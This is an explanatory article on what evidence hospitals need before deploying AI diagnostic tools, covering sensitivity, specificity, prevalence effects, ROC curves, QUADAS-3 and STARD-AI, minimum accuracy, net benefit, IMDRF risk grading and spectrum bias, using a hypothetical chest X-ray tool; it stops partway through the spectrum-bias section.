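# What evidence to require before deploying AI assessment tools in clinical care

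## How the accuracy of a diagnostic test is measured

AI assessment tools are computer programs that take data about a patient and return a finding, a risk score or a suggested diagnosis. Developers build most of them by machine learning, adjusting a program until its answers match the diagnoses doctors have already made in many past cases. Hospitals and general practices that buy these tools have to decide whether each one is good enough to use on patients, and the first thing they see is usually a claim about accuracy. Long before AI, medicine had methods for checking such claims about blood tests and scans, and most of those methods apply to software with little change.

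Some AI assessment tools read images, such as programs that look for broken bones on CT scans. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* reviews both research versions and commercial products. Other tools compute a risk from a patient's records. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a formula that uses demographic, clinical and laboratory measurements to predict whether a patient having surgery for an obstructing bowel cancer will need a permanent stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties. The formula is ordinary regression, a statistical method much older than deep learning, but the same performance measures apply to both. In psychiatry and neurology, a tool might score a recorded conversation for signs of dementia, or questionnaire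 answers for depression. A language-model assistant takes a typed account of the patient's symptoms and history and lists possible diagnoses. A program that only books appointments or types up consultations is not an assessment tool, because it makes no judgement about the patient's health.

### Comparing a test with the truth

An accuracy study runs a test on a group of people and compares the results with those of a more trustworthy method. The test being evaluated, here the AI tool, is called the index test. The disease or state it should detect is the target condition. The more trustworthy method, which the study uses to decide whether each person has that condition, is the reference standard. Bell, Macaskill and Loy (2020), in *Test accuracy and potential sources of bias in diagnostic test evaluation*, describe the reference standard as the best method available and keep the term "gold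 standard" for a method that makes no errors. Many reference standards make errors, which distort the accuracy figures.

Their worked example is a magnetic resonance scan for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. The reference standard was digital subtraction angiography, an invasive procedure in which a doctor threads a catheter into an artery and injects dye. Of 31 people with a suspected aneurysm, angiography found one in 23. The scan picked up 21 of those and missed 2. Among the 8 people without an aneurysm, it cleared 6 and wrongly flagged 2. Any accuracy study with a yes-or-no result comes down to four counts like these, which researchers set out in a two-by-two table:

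| | Has the condition (reference standard) | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Index test flags the patient | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Index test clears the patient | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of people with the condition whom the test flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of people without the condition whom the test clears.
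- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged people who have the condition.
- Negative predictive value = TN / (TN + FN), the share of cleared people who do not have it.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns of the table, among people whose true state the study has already established. A clinician has the test result and wants to know the diagnosis, so she needs the predictive values, which are calculated along the rows. In the aneurysm study, sensitivity was 21/23 (91%) and specificity was 6/8 (75%). The predictive values were also 91% and 75%, because the scan happened to produce two false positives and two false negatives. The two pairs of figures would no longer match if the mix of patients changed.

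The specificity also comes from only eight people, a count readers need in order to interpret the percentage. One more false alarm would have lowered it from 75% to 63%, and its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from about 41% to 93%. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (Barioni, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), a guide for people who read studies of AI in dental and facial imaging, recommends reading sensitivity and specificity together with their confidence intervals.

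### What prevalence does to a positive result

Imagine a tool that reads chest X-rays ordered in primary care and flags those that may show lung cancer. The manufacturer claims a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Suppose that 10,000 patients have such an X-ray and that 200 of them have lung cancer. The prevalence, meaning the share of the tested patients who have the condition, is then 2%. If the claim holds, the results look like this:

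| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the X-ray | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Tool clears the X-ray | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The tool finds 180 cancers and misses 20. It also flags 980 people who do not have cancer, so its positive predictive value is 180/1,160, or 15.5%. About five in six of the patients it flags do not have cancer. The negative predictive value is 99.8%, largely because 98% of these patients did not have lung cancer. For the same reason, the overall share of correct answers is a poor guide to the tool's performance. The tool classifies 90% of the patients correctly, but a program that cleared every X-ray would classify 98% correctly.

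Now suppose the manufacturer tests the tool on a collection of 10,000 X-rays of which half show cancer. Sensitivity and specificity are still 90%. The tool flags 4,500 of the 5,000 cancers and 500 of the 5,000 other X-rays, and its positive predictive value is 4,500/5,000, or 90%. The software is identical; only the patients have changed. The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

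The last product in the formula represents the false alarms. When a condition is rare, almost no one tested has it, so even a small error rate among people without it can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

| Prevalence | Cancers among 10,000 | Cancers flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 2% | 200 | 180 | 980 | 15.5% |
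| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |

Higher sensitivity would do little to raise the positive predictive value. If the tool caught all 200 cancers at 2% prevalence and 90% specificity, the value would rise only to about 17%. For half of its flags to be correct at 90% sensitivity, the tool would need a specificity of about 98.2%.

Bell and colleagues do the same calculation for the aneurysm scan. Among the 31 people with a suspected aneurysm, the prevalence was 74% and the scan's positive predictive value was 91%. If 100,000 people were screened and the prevalence was 2%, the scan would flag 1,826 people correctly and 24,500 wrongly, and its positive predictive value would fall to 6.9%.

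A high prevalence in a study is not in itself a flaw. Van Calster and colleagues use data from 894 women to test ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant in women about to have surgery. Of these women, 434 (49%) had a malignant tumour. That figure may be normal for a surgical centre, and the study's predictive values would apply to other centres with similar patients, but not to a general practice.

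These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in different groups of patients, but they often do not. Bell and colleagues point out that prevalence tends to vary along with other things, such as how severe the disease is and where in the diagnostic process the test comes. A tool that finds large, obvious tumours in hospital patients may miss small ones in primary care, which is an example of spectrum bias. The 15.5% is therefore only what the manufacturer's figures imply, and the real value could well be lower.

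### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Most AI tools produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the tool flags a patient. A higher threshold generally means fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The aneurysm scan, for example, measured the width of a bulge in millimetres. The sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 75% given above are for a threshold of 3 mm. At 4 mm, sensitivity drops to 74% (17 of 23) and specificity rises to 87.5% (7 of 8). Among those 31 people, the higher threshold avoids one false alarm but misses four more aneurysms.

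A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity at every possible threshold. It plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity, which is the share of people without the condition whom the test wrongly flags. The curve for a perfect test runs up the left edge and along the top, so the area under the curve (AUC or AUROC) is 1. The curve for a test no better than chance is a diagonal line, with an area of 0.5. The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it.

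Papers on medical AI often report the area under the curve first, but it leaves out most of what a buyer needs. It depends only on how the tool ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its area under the curve at 0.91, although its predictions would then count against advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk of cancer. The model would be poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks would not match the observed rates. They add that no value of the area under the curve shows that a model is useful. The area also covers all thresholds together, while a clinic will run the tool at one, so a buyer needs the sensitivity and specificity at that threshold.

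Choosing the threshold is, in their view, a medical question. They object to the common habit of picking the point where sensitivity plus specificity is highest, because it treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. For ADNEX, doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds ranging from 5%, or 19 unnecessary operations for each justified one, to 40%, or three unnecessary operations for every two justified ones. Two hospitals could therefore reasonably use the same model with different thresholds.

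The threshold should be chosen before the study begins. A team that tries many thresholds on its study patients and reports the best one has fitted the test to those patients. Bell and colleagues list this among the practices that can make a test look more accurate than it is.

### The ideal trial as a yardstick

A claim of 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity can come from a careful study or a careless one. People who write systematic reviews, which gather and appraise all the studies on a question, have long used the QUADAS tool to tell them apart. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) is the latest version, published in February 2026. The University of Bristol, which hosts the tool's website, recommends it for reviews of tests used in diagnosis, screening or staging.

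The main new feature is the "ideal test accuracy trial". Before looking at any study, reviewers state their question and describe the trial that would best answer it. For each real study, they then draw a flow diagram, select the accuracy estimates that matter, and judge each estimate's risk of bias and applicability. Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in the study made the estimate too high or too low. Applicability is whether the patients, test and condition match those in the reviewers' question. Reviewers judge risk of bias in four domains (participants, index test, target condition and analysis) and applicability in only the first three.

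An ideal trial of the chest X-ray tool might enrol every adult whose general practitioner orders a chest X-ray, one after another, at practices like those where the tool will run, rather than combining known cancers from a hospital archive with healthy volunteers. Researchers use the version of the software that is on sale, at a threshold fixed in advance. Every patient, whether or not the tool flags the X-ray, gets the same reference standard for lung cancer, and the people who apply it do not know what the tool found. The analysis accounts for everyone who entered the trial, including patients whose X-ray the software could not process. Such a trial would be expensive, since at a prevalence of 2% it takes 10,000 patients to find 200 cancers. Most real studies will fall short of this ideal, but a reviewer can use it to identify where.

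Whiting and colleagues also switched from judging whole studies to judging individual estimates. One paper may report sensitivity at a threshold its researchers fixed in advance and at another they chose afterwards because it gave the best results, and the second figure is less trustworthy.

In an early application, *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma* (October 2026) reviewed studies of a laboratory stain that detects a mutation in bowel tumours. The reviewers rated 20 of 28 estimates at high risk of bias because of how the studies had chosen their participants, 16 on the target condition, 13 on the index test and 11 on the analysis. The causes included hand-picked groups of patients, thresholds set after the fact and the exclusion of unclear results. The stain does not use AI, so these faults are not unique to studies of AI tools.

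AI brings its own risks of bias to studies of diagnostic accuracy. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (August 2026), a review of programs that look for bone loss on dental X-rays, kept QUADAS-2, an older tool for judging risk of bias, and added five questions. These were whether any patient appeared in both the training data and the test set, whether the test set came from an outside source or several centres, whether the people labelling the images could see the program's output or other clinical data, whether researchers had selected images for their quality, and whether they had justified the sample size. Shared patients were enough on their own for a rating of high risk of bias. If one X-ray of a person is in the training data and another is in the test set, the program may do well on the second partly because it has learned from the first.

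### Good reporting and good design

Readers can make these judgements only if the published paper reports the facts they need. STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, is a checklist of what a diagnostic accuracy study should report. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) extended the 2015 version to AI. More than 240 people took part in the consensus process, which produced 18 new or modified items. Researchers should now describe their datasets, the AI index test and how they evaluated it, and any concerns about bias and fairness, such as whether the tool works less well for some groups of patients. Barioni and colleagues list details that the guideline emphasises, including where the data came from, who labelled them, how the researchers preprocessed them and whether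 they evaluated the tool on outside data. A reader of a STARD-AI paper on the chest X-ray tool should be able to find out which hospitals supplied the X-rays and how the team decided which patients had cancer.

The April 2026 review *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* notes that the guideline's length may put authors off and that it depends on journals and regulators to adopt it. A larger problem for buyers is that a fully reported study can still be badly designed. Suppose the manufacturer had tested the chest X-ray tool on 500 patients with advanced lung cancer and 500 healthy volunteers, had picked the threshold afterwards because it gave 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and had reported all of this. The paper could satisfy every item on the checklist, but its figures would almost certainly be too high for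 primary care. A reader could tell this only because the paper described the study design openly.

Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, object to scoring studies by how many checklist items they satisfy. Researchers who do this don't agree on a pass mark, so one team may call a paper well reported at 70% of the items while another requires 80%. Logullo and colleagues, who work at a UK centre that promotes complete reporting of health research, describe the checklists as guidance for writing and recommend tools such as QUADAS for judging bias. A completed STARD-AI checklist in a sales pack helps a buyer find the facts about the study, but someone still has to appraise the study.

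### From the laboratory to patients

Even a well-designed accuracy study gives a buyer only part of the evidence needed. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good statistical performance doesn't establish that a model can aid decisions, because the statistics leave out the harm that each kind of error does. Evidence on a tool normally builds up in stages. In internal validation, developers test the tool in the laboratory on patients from the same source as the training data. In external validation, researchers run the finished tool on patients from another place, period or type of clinic. Researchers then study how clinicians use it. Clinicians may follow a flag on an X-ray, overrule it or stop paying attention after repeated false alarms, so the accuracy of the clinician and the tool together can differ a great deal from that of the software alone. The last stage measures whether the people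 whose cancers the tool finds live longer or better, and what happens to the people it flags who don't have cancer. Each stage generally costs more than the one before it, and a developer whose tool misses cancers at a second hospital has no reason yet to pay for a trial on patients.

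## Stating what the tool is for and how accurate it must be

Whether 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity are good enough for the chest X-ray tool depends on how a hospital will use it. If the software clears X-rays that no radiologist will look at, the 20 cancers it misses in every 10,000 patients go unnoticed until the patients get worse. If a radiologist reads every X-ray and uses the software as a second opinion, she has her usual chance of finding those 20 cancers, and the 980 false alarms become the bigger worry. Hospitals therefore need different evidence for each use before they buy the software.

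### Writing down the intended use

A product's intended use is the purpose its manufacturer gives it in the specifications, instructions and other information it supplies. A template for stating it appears in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. The manufacturer names the medical purpose, disease, patients, users, place of use and any contraindications, then describes the software's input data, its output and how the output fits into the patient's care. IMDRF advises against general or open-ended wording. It also treats otherwise identical products with different contexts of use as distinct devices, so good results for the X-ray tool in a specialist chest clinic do not automatically carry over to general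 practice.

Researchers need much the same information to plan a study. In *Targeted test evaluation*, Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) ask them to specify the condition the test should detect, which patients will be tested, in what setting, and which other tests those patients already get. Sales material often leaves out the other tests, but a buyer needs to know them to work out what would happen without the tool.

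A manufacturer might describe the X-ray tool as software that assists in detecting lung abnormalities. That description is so broad that a study from a screening programme, an emergency department or a cancer centre would seem to support it. A more useful statement would be: "The software is for adults aged 40 or over whose general practitioner has ordered a chest X-ray because of symptoms. It flags X-rays that may show lung cancer. A radiologist reads every X-ray with the flag in view and decides whether to recommend a CT scan. Without the software, the same radiologist reads the X-ray alone." A buyer can check a study against each sentence. For example, a study that compared the software with no reading at all does not account for what the radiologist would have found without the software.

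### Replacement, triage or addition

Most accuracy studies test a new method without comparing it with the existing one. *Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) argues that this comparison matters most, and that its form depends on the new test's role. The new test can replace an existing test, decide who goes on to have it (triage), or follow it as an add-on. The X-ray tool could play any of these roles. Suppose that the hospital's radiologists, reading alone, find 80% of lung cancers and correctly clear 97% of the other patients. Among 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have lung cancer, they would find 160 cancers, miss 40, and raise 294 false alarms.

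If the tool replaced the radiologists' reading, it would find 20 more cancers and raise 686 more false alarms. Korevaar and colleagues say a replacement test should generally be at least as sensitive and specific as the old one, and on these figures the tool falls well short on specificity. Bossuyt and colleagues recommend testing both methods in the same patients against the same reference standard. Researchers can sometimes save effort by applying the reference standard only to patients who test positive on at least one test. One team did this when it compared self-collected swabs for human papillomavirus with cervical smears, and offered colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix, to women who tested positive on either. The team could not calculate the sensitivity or specificity of either test, but it could estimate how many more true and false positives one gave than the other.

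In triage, the tool would go first and the radiologists would read only the 1,160 X-rays it flagged, which would cut their reading by 88%. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a radiologist's time. A missed cancer is far more serious, since nobody else will look at the X-ray. Doctors use the Ottawa ankle rules, a short set of checks, in the same way to decide which patients with a hurt ankle can go without an X-ray. Korevaar and colleagues point out that a triage test with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of only 30% could be useful, because it spares 30% of the people without the condition further testing and misses one case in a thousand. A triage study therefore has to concentrate on patients whom the tool clears and the existing test flags. Buyers should also check what the manufacturer means by "triage", since some triage products only move flagged images up the radiologist's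 queue. If one of those products misses a case, the diagnosis is delayed, but a radiologist still reads the image.

As an add-on, the tool might check the 9,546 X-rays that the radiologists had cleared, 40 of which show cancer. If it caught 90% of those, it would find 36 more cancers and raise about 950 false alarms. It would probably do worse, because the cancers a radiologist misses tend to be the faint ones. If it caught only half, there would be nearly 48 false alarms for each extra cancer found. The manufacturer's 90% sensitivity was measured in all patients, so it doesn't show how many of these missed cancers the tool would catch. A study would have to take patients whom radiologists had cleared and apply the reference standard to those the tool flags. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, a January 2026 guide to designing accuracy studies, recommends stating how the results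 of several tests will be combined and reporting how strongly they correlate. The correlation matters because a second reading adds little if the software and the radiologist tend to miss the same cancers.

Add-on tests can also reduce false positives. Bossuyt and colleagues give the example of general practitioners who screen for depression with two questions. Also asking whether the patient wants help raises specificity without affecting sensitivity. A hospital could use the X-ray tool this way by scanning only patients that both the radiologist and the software flagged, but it would then miss every cancer that either one failed to flag.

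Korevaar and colleagues also list tests that open up a pathway where none existed, such as a screening programme. Researchers then have to compare the test with doing nothing and count the harm of testing people who would otherwise have been left alone.

Researchers who compare tests often describe the comparison vaguely. Vali, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies*, examined 100 comparative studies and found that 36 did not state the comparison as an objective or hypothesis. Of the 59 studies where it mattered whether the people interpreting one test knew the results of the other, 40 did not make this clear.

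### Fixing the minimum before the study

Once the tool's role is settled, the team should set the required accuracy before seeing any results, because without a target it can describe almost any result as promising. Few teams do this. Korevaar and colleagues cite a survey of 126 accuracy studies in which only 12% reported a statistical test of any hypothesis and no more than 11% justified their sample size.

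One method for setting minimum accuracy starts with a hypothetical group of 100 patients like those who will have the test. Using the expected prevalence, the team works out what will happen to patients after a positive and a negative result. It then decides how many missed cases and false alarms it would accept among the 100, given the harm each does. These limits determine the minimum sensitivity and specificity. The test passes only if the lower ends of the confidence intervals for both measures are above the minimums.

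Their worked example is a study of children with sore throats, about 35% of whom have a streptococcal infection that antibiotics can treat. The researchers wanted to know whether simple scoring rules could identify children whom a paediatrician could treat, or leave untreated, without a swab. Experts had suggested that a strategy should find at least 80–90% of infections, because missed ones can spread or cause complications, so the researchers set the minimum sensitivity at 85%. At that level, doctors would prescribe antibiotics to about 30 of the 35 infected children in every 100. Doctors were prescribing them to at least 60 in 100, and the researchers wanted no more than 40. This left room for 10 prescriptions among the 65 children without the infection, so the minimum specificity was also about 85%.

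None of the rules passed. One had both estimates above 85%, but its confidence intervals extended below the minimum, possibly because the study was too small. Korevaar and colleagues calculate that a team expecting a sensitivity of 92% would have needed 179 infected children, and therefore to recruit about 510 children with sore throats.

A panel of general practitioners, radiologists and patients could reason in the same way about the X-ray tool as a replacement. The panel might decide that the tool must miss no more than 30 of the 200 cancers, since the radiologists miss 40, and that the hospital could cope with about 1,180 unnecessary CT scans. The minimums would then be 85% sensitivity and 88% specificity. If the tool's true sensitivity is 90%, as the manufacturer claims, the standard sample-size formula gives 378 patients with lung cancer, or about 18,900 patients in total at a prevalence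 of 2%. This allows a 5% chance of passing a tool that only just misses the minimum and a 90% chance of passing this one. Checking the specificity takes only about 2,100 people without cancer, so the study's size depends on the number of cancers needed. If the panel set the minimum sensitivity at 90%, a tool whose true sensitivity was exactly 90% would almost always fail.

A study team can also use minimums set by others. *Diagnostic accuracy of active pulmonary tuberculosis screening during detention admission*, a review of tests given to people entering detention, adopts a 2014 World Health Organization consensus that a tuberculosis screening test should reach at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. For pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, Korevaar and colleagues report that doctors commonly accept a strategy for ruling out the clot without a scan if no more than 3% of the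 patients it clears develop a clot within three months. The limit is 3% because that was the failure rate after a normal result on pulmonary angiography, an invasive test doctors already trusted.

An option that takes more work is to model the consequences in detail. *Minimally acceptable criteria and required sample size for an accuracy study*, published in June 2026, follows Korevaar's steps for a non-invasive prenatal test for sickle cell disease in England. But it weighs the consequences of each error with a decision tree, a model of what happens to patients after each possible result.

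### Net benefit

Minimum sensitivity and specificity requirements do not help much in choosing between two options when one has higher sensitivity and the other higher specificity, as with the X-ray tool and the radiologists. Net benefit combines missed cases and false positives into one number, weighted by how much each matters to the patient. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains the method using the example of men deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy.

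For the X-ray tool the decision is whether to have a CT scan. Let p be the risk of lung cancer at which a patient would be undecided: she would decline the scan at any lower risk and want it at any higher one. Write B for the good that a scan does someone who has cancer and H for the harm it does someone who doesn't. At risk p the expected good, p × B, equals the expected harm, (1 − p) × H, so H/B = p/(1 − p). If each cancer found counts as 1, each unnecessary scan therefore costs p/(1 − p). Adding up over n patients, with TP true positives and FP false positives, gives

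net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p).

*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 20%. The odds at 20% are one to four, so he treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

For a patient who would want a CT scan once her risk of lung cancer reached 3%, the harm of one unnecessary scan is 3/97, or about 0.031, of the benefit of finding one cancer, so finding one cancer justifies about 32 unnecessary scans. If everyone the tool flags has a scan and nobody else does, the claimed accuracy and a prevalence of 2% give a net benefit of 0.018 − 0.098 × 0.031, or about 0.015. That is equivalent to finding 150 cancers in 10,000 patients with no unnecessary scans. Scanning everyone would find all 200 cancers, but the 9,800 unnecessary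 scans would reduce the net benefit to −0.010. Scanning nobody has a net benefit of 0.

| p | Scan everyone | Scan those the tool flags | Scan those the radiologists flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 3% | −0.010 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 10% | −0.089 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 25% | −0.307 | −0.015 | 0.006 |

Using the tool is better than scanning nobody if p is below the risk of cancer among the patients it flags (180/1,160, or 15.5%). It is better than scanning everyone if p is above the risk among the patients it clears (20/8,840, or about 0.2%). For most patients, p probably falls between those limits, so the tool seems to do well.

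But a bad tool could also beat both scanning everyone and scanning nobody. One with 90% specificity and only 30% sensitivity would do so at p = 3%, with a net benefit of about 0.003, although it would miss 140 of the 200 cancers. The more important comparison is between the tool being assessed and the radiologists, who have about the same net benefit at p = 3%. Below about 2.8% the tool is better, because the extra cancers it finds are worth the extra scans, and above that the radiologists are better. Vickers and colleagues recommend a test for clinical use if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable preferences. On these figures, neither option meets that standard unless every reasonable value of p is on the same side of 2.8%.

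The calculation also shows a weakness in the panel's minimums. A tool that only just met them, with 85% sensitivity and 88% specificity, would find 10 more cancers than the radiologists but cause about 880 more unnecessary scans. That trade-off is worthwhile only for patients who would want a CT scan even at a cancer risk of about 1.1%. The panel might hold that view, but it should know that its minimums imply it.

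Net benefit leaves out the cost and trouble of running the test. If the tool and the radiologists have the same net benefit, a hospital short of radiologists might reasonably prefer the tool. A hospital with long waits for CT scans would lean toward the radiologists, because the tool sends 1,160 patients for scans and the radiologists send 454.

### Who decides how bad each error is

The value of p depends partly on medical facts. Vickers and colleagues describe a preventive drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, and the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, it's worth taking only for people whose heart attack risk is at least 10%. If the drug cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. Similarly, p for lung cancer should be lower if earlier treatment helps more, and higher if a scan and its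 follow-up tests do more harm. The value of p also depends on what people care about, which varies from person to person.

Patients seem willing to accept many tests. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, patients considered scenarios with different risks of cancer, and 92% chose to have a chest X-ray whether the risk of lung cancer was 1% or 10%. *Patient preferences for investigating cancer-related symptoms in Australian general practice* reports an experiment with 3,013 adults aged 40 or over, who were more inclined to decline testing when symptoms carried a cancer risk of 1% or less. Their choices depended mainly on waiting times and cost, and they did not see the risk as a number.

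Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked patients and professionals to weigh missed cases against false alarms in screening for bowel cancer. Both groups put more weight on avoiding missed cases. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* reports that women would accept 500 false positives in breast screening for one additional cancer found. If patients felt the same about CT scans, p would be just under 0.2%, and scanning everyone would have a slightly higher net benefit than using the tool. Few hospitals could scan everyone. Survey respondents also don't have to wait behind other patients for the scanner, so their answers can't settle the matter alone.

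Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) write in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* that developers largely set performance targets, and that it is often unclear how far they considered users' preferences. The researchers posted questionnaires to 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden that described how well humans assess chest pain, sore throats and heart tracings. Both groups wanted AI to be more accurate than humans at all three. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, which leaves some doubt about how well the results reflect the population, according to the University of Gothenburg's summary of the study, *AI must outperform physicians*.

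Other studies also found that some people want AI to be more accurate than a typical clinician. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 44 staff at a Danish radiology department would accept errors in 11.3% of human readings of knee osteoarthritis but 6.8% of AI readings. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* found that 30.3% of the Australian dermatologists surveyed wanted an AI tool to match the best-performing dermatologist before they would use it. Some people in the studies reviewed by *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* wanted AI to work flawlessly.

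One reason to hold software to a higher standard than a doctor is that a faulty program can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that runs it. But a patient whose X-ray would otherwise wait three weeks for a reading may be better off with a tool somewhat less accurate than a radiologist. Arvidsson and colleagues similarly argue that even modest accuracy can be worthwhile if it saves work or gives more people access to care. Requiring near-perfect accuracy does not account for what happens to patients while they wait for such a tool.

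It makes sense for clinicians and patients to agree a plausible range for p, and for statisticians to work out whether the tool beats current practice across it. The manufacturer should supply the data and let the hospital adjust the threshold. The software could show the estimated risk as well as a flag, so that a doctor can take account of whether a patient is frail and dreads more tests, or is younger and wants certainty. This works only if the estimated risks are well calibrated.

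Critics can fairly call fixed minimums arbitrary. A different panel might have chosen 90% where the sore throat researchers chose 85%, and passing a tool at 85.1% while failing another at 84.9% gives too much weight to a tiny difference. Setting separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity can also reject the better tool. Under the X-ray panel's minimums, software with 99% sensitivity and 87% specificity would fail, while software with 85% sensitivity and 88% specificity would pass, even though the first has a higher net benefit at p = 3% (about 0.016, compared with about 0.013).

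The objection is a good reason to treat a minimum as a summary of an argument that others can check, and to report net benefit beside it, but not to go without a minimum. A team that doesn't choose one in advance still has to decide whether the tool is good enough, and it will do so after seeing the results, when it is easiest to be generous. Korevaar and colleagues acknowledge that a test can fail because the study was too small or the minimum too strict, and that a passing result may still come from a biased study. Using net benefit also involves a judgement, because someone has to choose a value for p. Vickers and colleagues reply that a test is of no use for making decisions if its users cannot name any threshold.

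### Grading tools by risk

The evidence should also be stronger when a wrong answer could do more harm. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) proposes a grid that grades software by how serious the patient's situation is and how much weight the output carries in the decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reproduces the grid on its website.

| What the output does | In a critical situation | In a serious situation | In a non-serious situation |
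|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | Category IV | Category III | Category II |
| Drives management | Category III | Category II | Category I |
| Only informs | Category II | Category I | Category I |

Category IV has the highest impact on patients. A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It is serious if accuracy is vital mainly to avoid unnecessary interventions, or if timely treatment matters for preventing lasting harm. Output used to treat or diagnose leads to immediate or near-term action. Output used to drive management helps a clinician reach a diagnosis or choose the next test. Output used only to inform does not lead to immediate or near-term action.

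With a radiologist reading every image, the X-ray tool drives management in a critical situation, so it belongs in category III. A program that scores questionnaires to help a general practitioner diagnose depression would be in category II, if depression counts as serious. If patients used it at home without professional support, it would move up to category III, because IMDRF treats a serious situation as critical when lay people use the software unaided. IMDRF puts software that estimates healthy people's risk of migraine in category I.

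A tool's category in the grid depends heavily on the verb its manufacturer chooses. IMDRF lists detecting a disease under diagnosis, but triage and identifying early signs under driving management, so the X-ray tool could fall in category IV or III depending on how its maker describes the same flag. IMDRF presents the grid as a common vocabulary, not a legal classification. Its 2025 document supplements the grid without prescribing a single correct category for any device. One factor it covers is how independently the software acts, from output that a clinician merely considers to output that takes effect without human involvement. At one intermediate level, the software filters out normal findings itself and sends only the abnormal ones to a clinician.

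Hospitals should therefore grade a tool by what their staff will do with its output, regardless of how it is marketed. Suppose a hospital buys the X-ray tool as a second reader, but a year later it is short of radiologists and stops having anyone read the X-rays the tool clears. The same software now rules out cancer on its own, which puts it in category IV, and the hospital has no evidence for that use.

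## Choosing the patients for an accuracy study

The manufacturer's figures of 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for the chest X-ray tool are averages over the patients in its test set. If those patients were easier to classify than the people general practitioners send for X-rays, both figures will be too high for general practice because of spectrum bias.

### How easy patients inflate accuracy

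In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why many tests had proved worthless after early optimism. One cause they identified was that researchers had studied too narrow a range of people, both with and without the disease. Their examples included a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that bowel cancers can release. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett report in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature* that 35 of 36 people with advanced bowel cancer had raised levels, while healthy people and people with various other conditions had much lower ones. When later researchers tried the test on people with earlier bowel cancers and on people with other cancers or gut disorders, its accuracy fell so far that doctors stopped using it for diagnosis or screening.

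A large tumour is easier to see on an X-ray than a small one behind the heart, so a study full of advanced cancers produces a high sensitivity. Scars and pneumonia can look very like a tumour, so a study produces a high specificity if most of its controls (the people without the condition) are healthy. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain the general mechanism in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases lie on a continuum from clearly absent to clearly present, and tests are most likely to misclassify people near the dividing line. A study that leaves these people out also leaves out many of the errors.

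Suppose that the manufacturer's test set and a typical clinic contain these mixes:

| Type of X-ray | Share in the test set | Share in the clinic | Tool is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cancer | 80% of cancers | 40% of cancers | 95% |
| Small cancer | 20% of cancers | 60% of cancers | 70% |
| Clear X-ray | 90% of controls | 50% of controls | 92% |
| Other lung disease | 10% of controls | 50% of controls | 72% |

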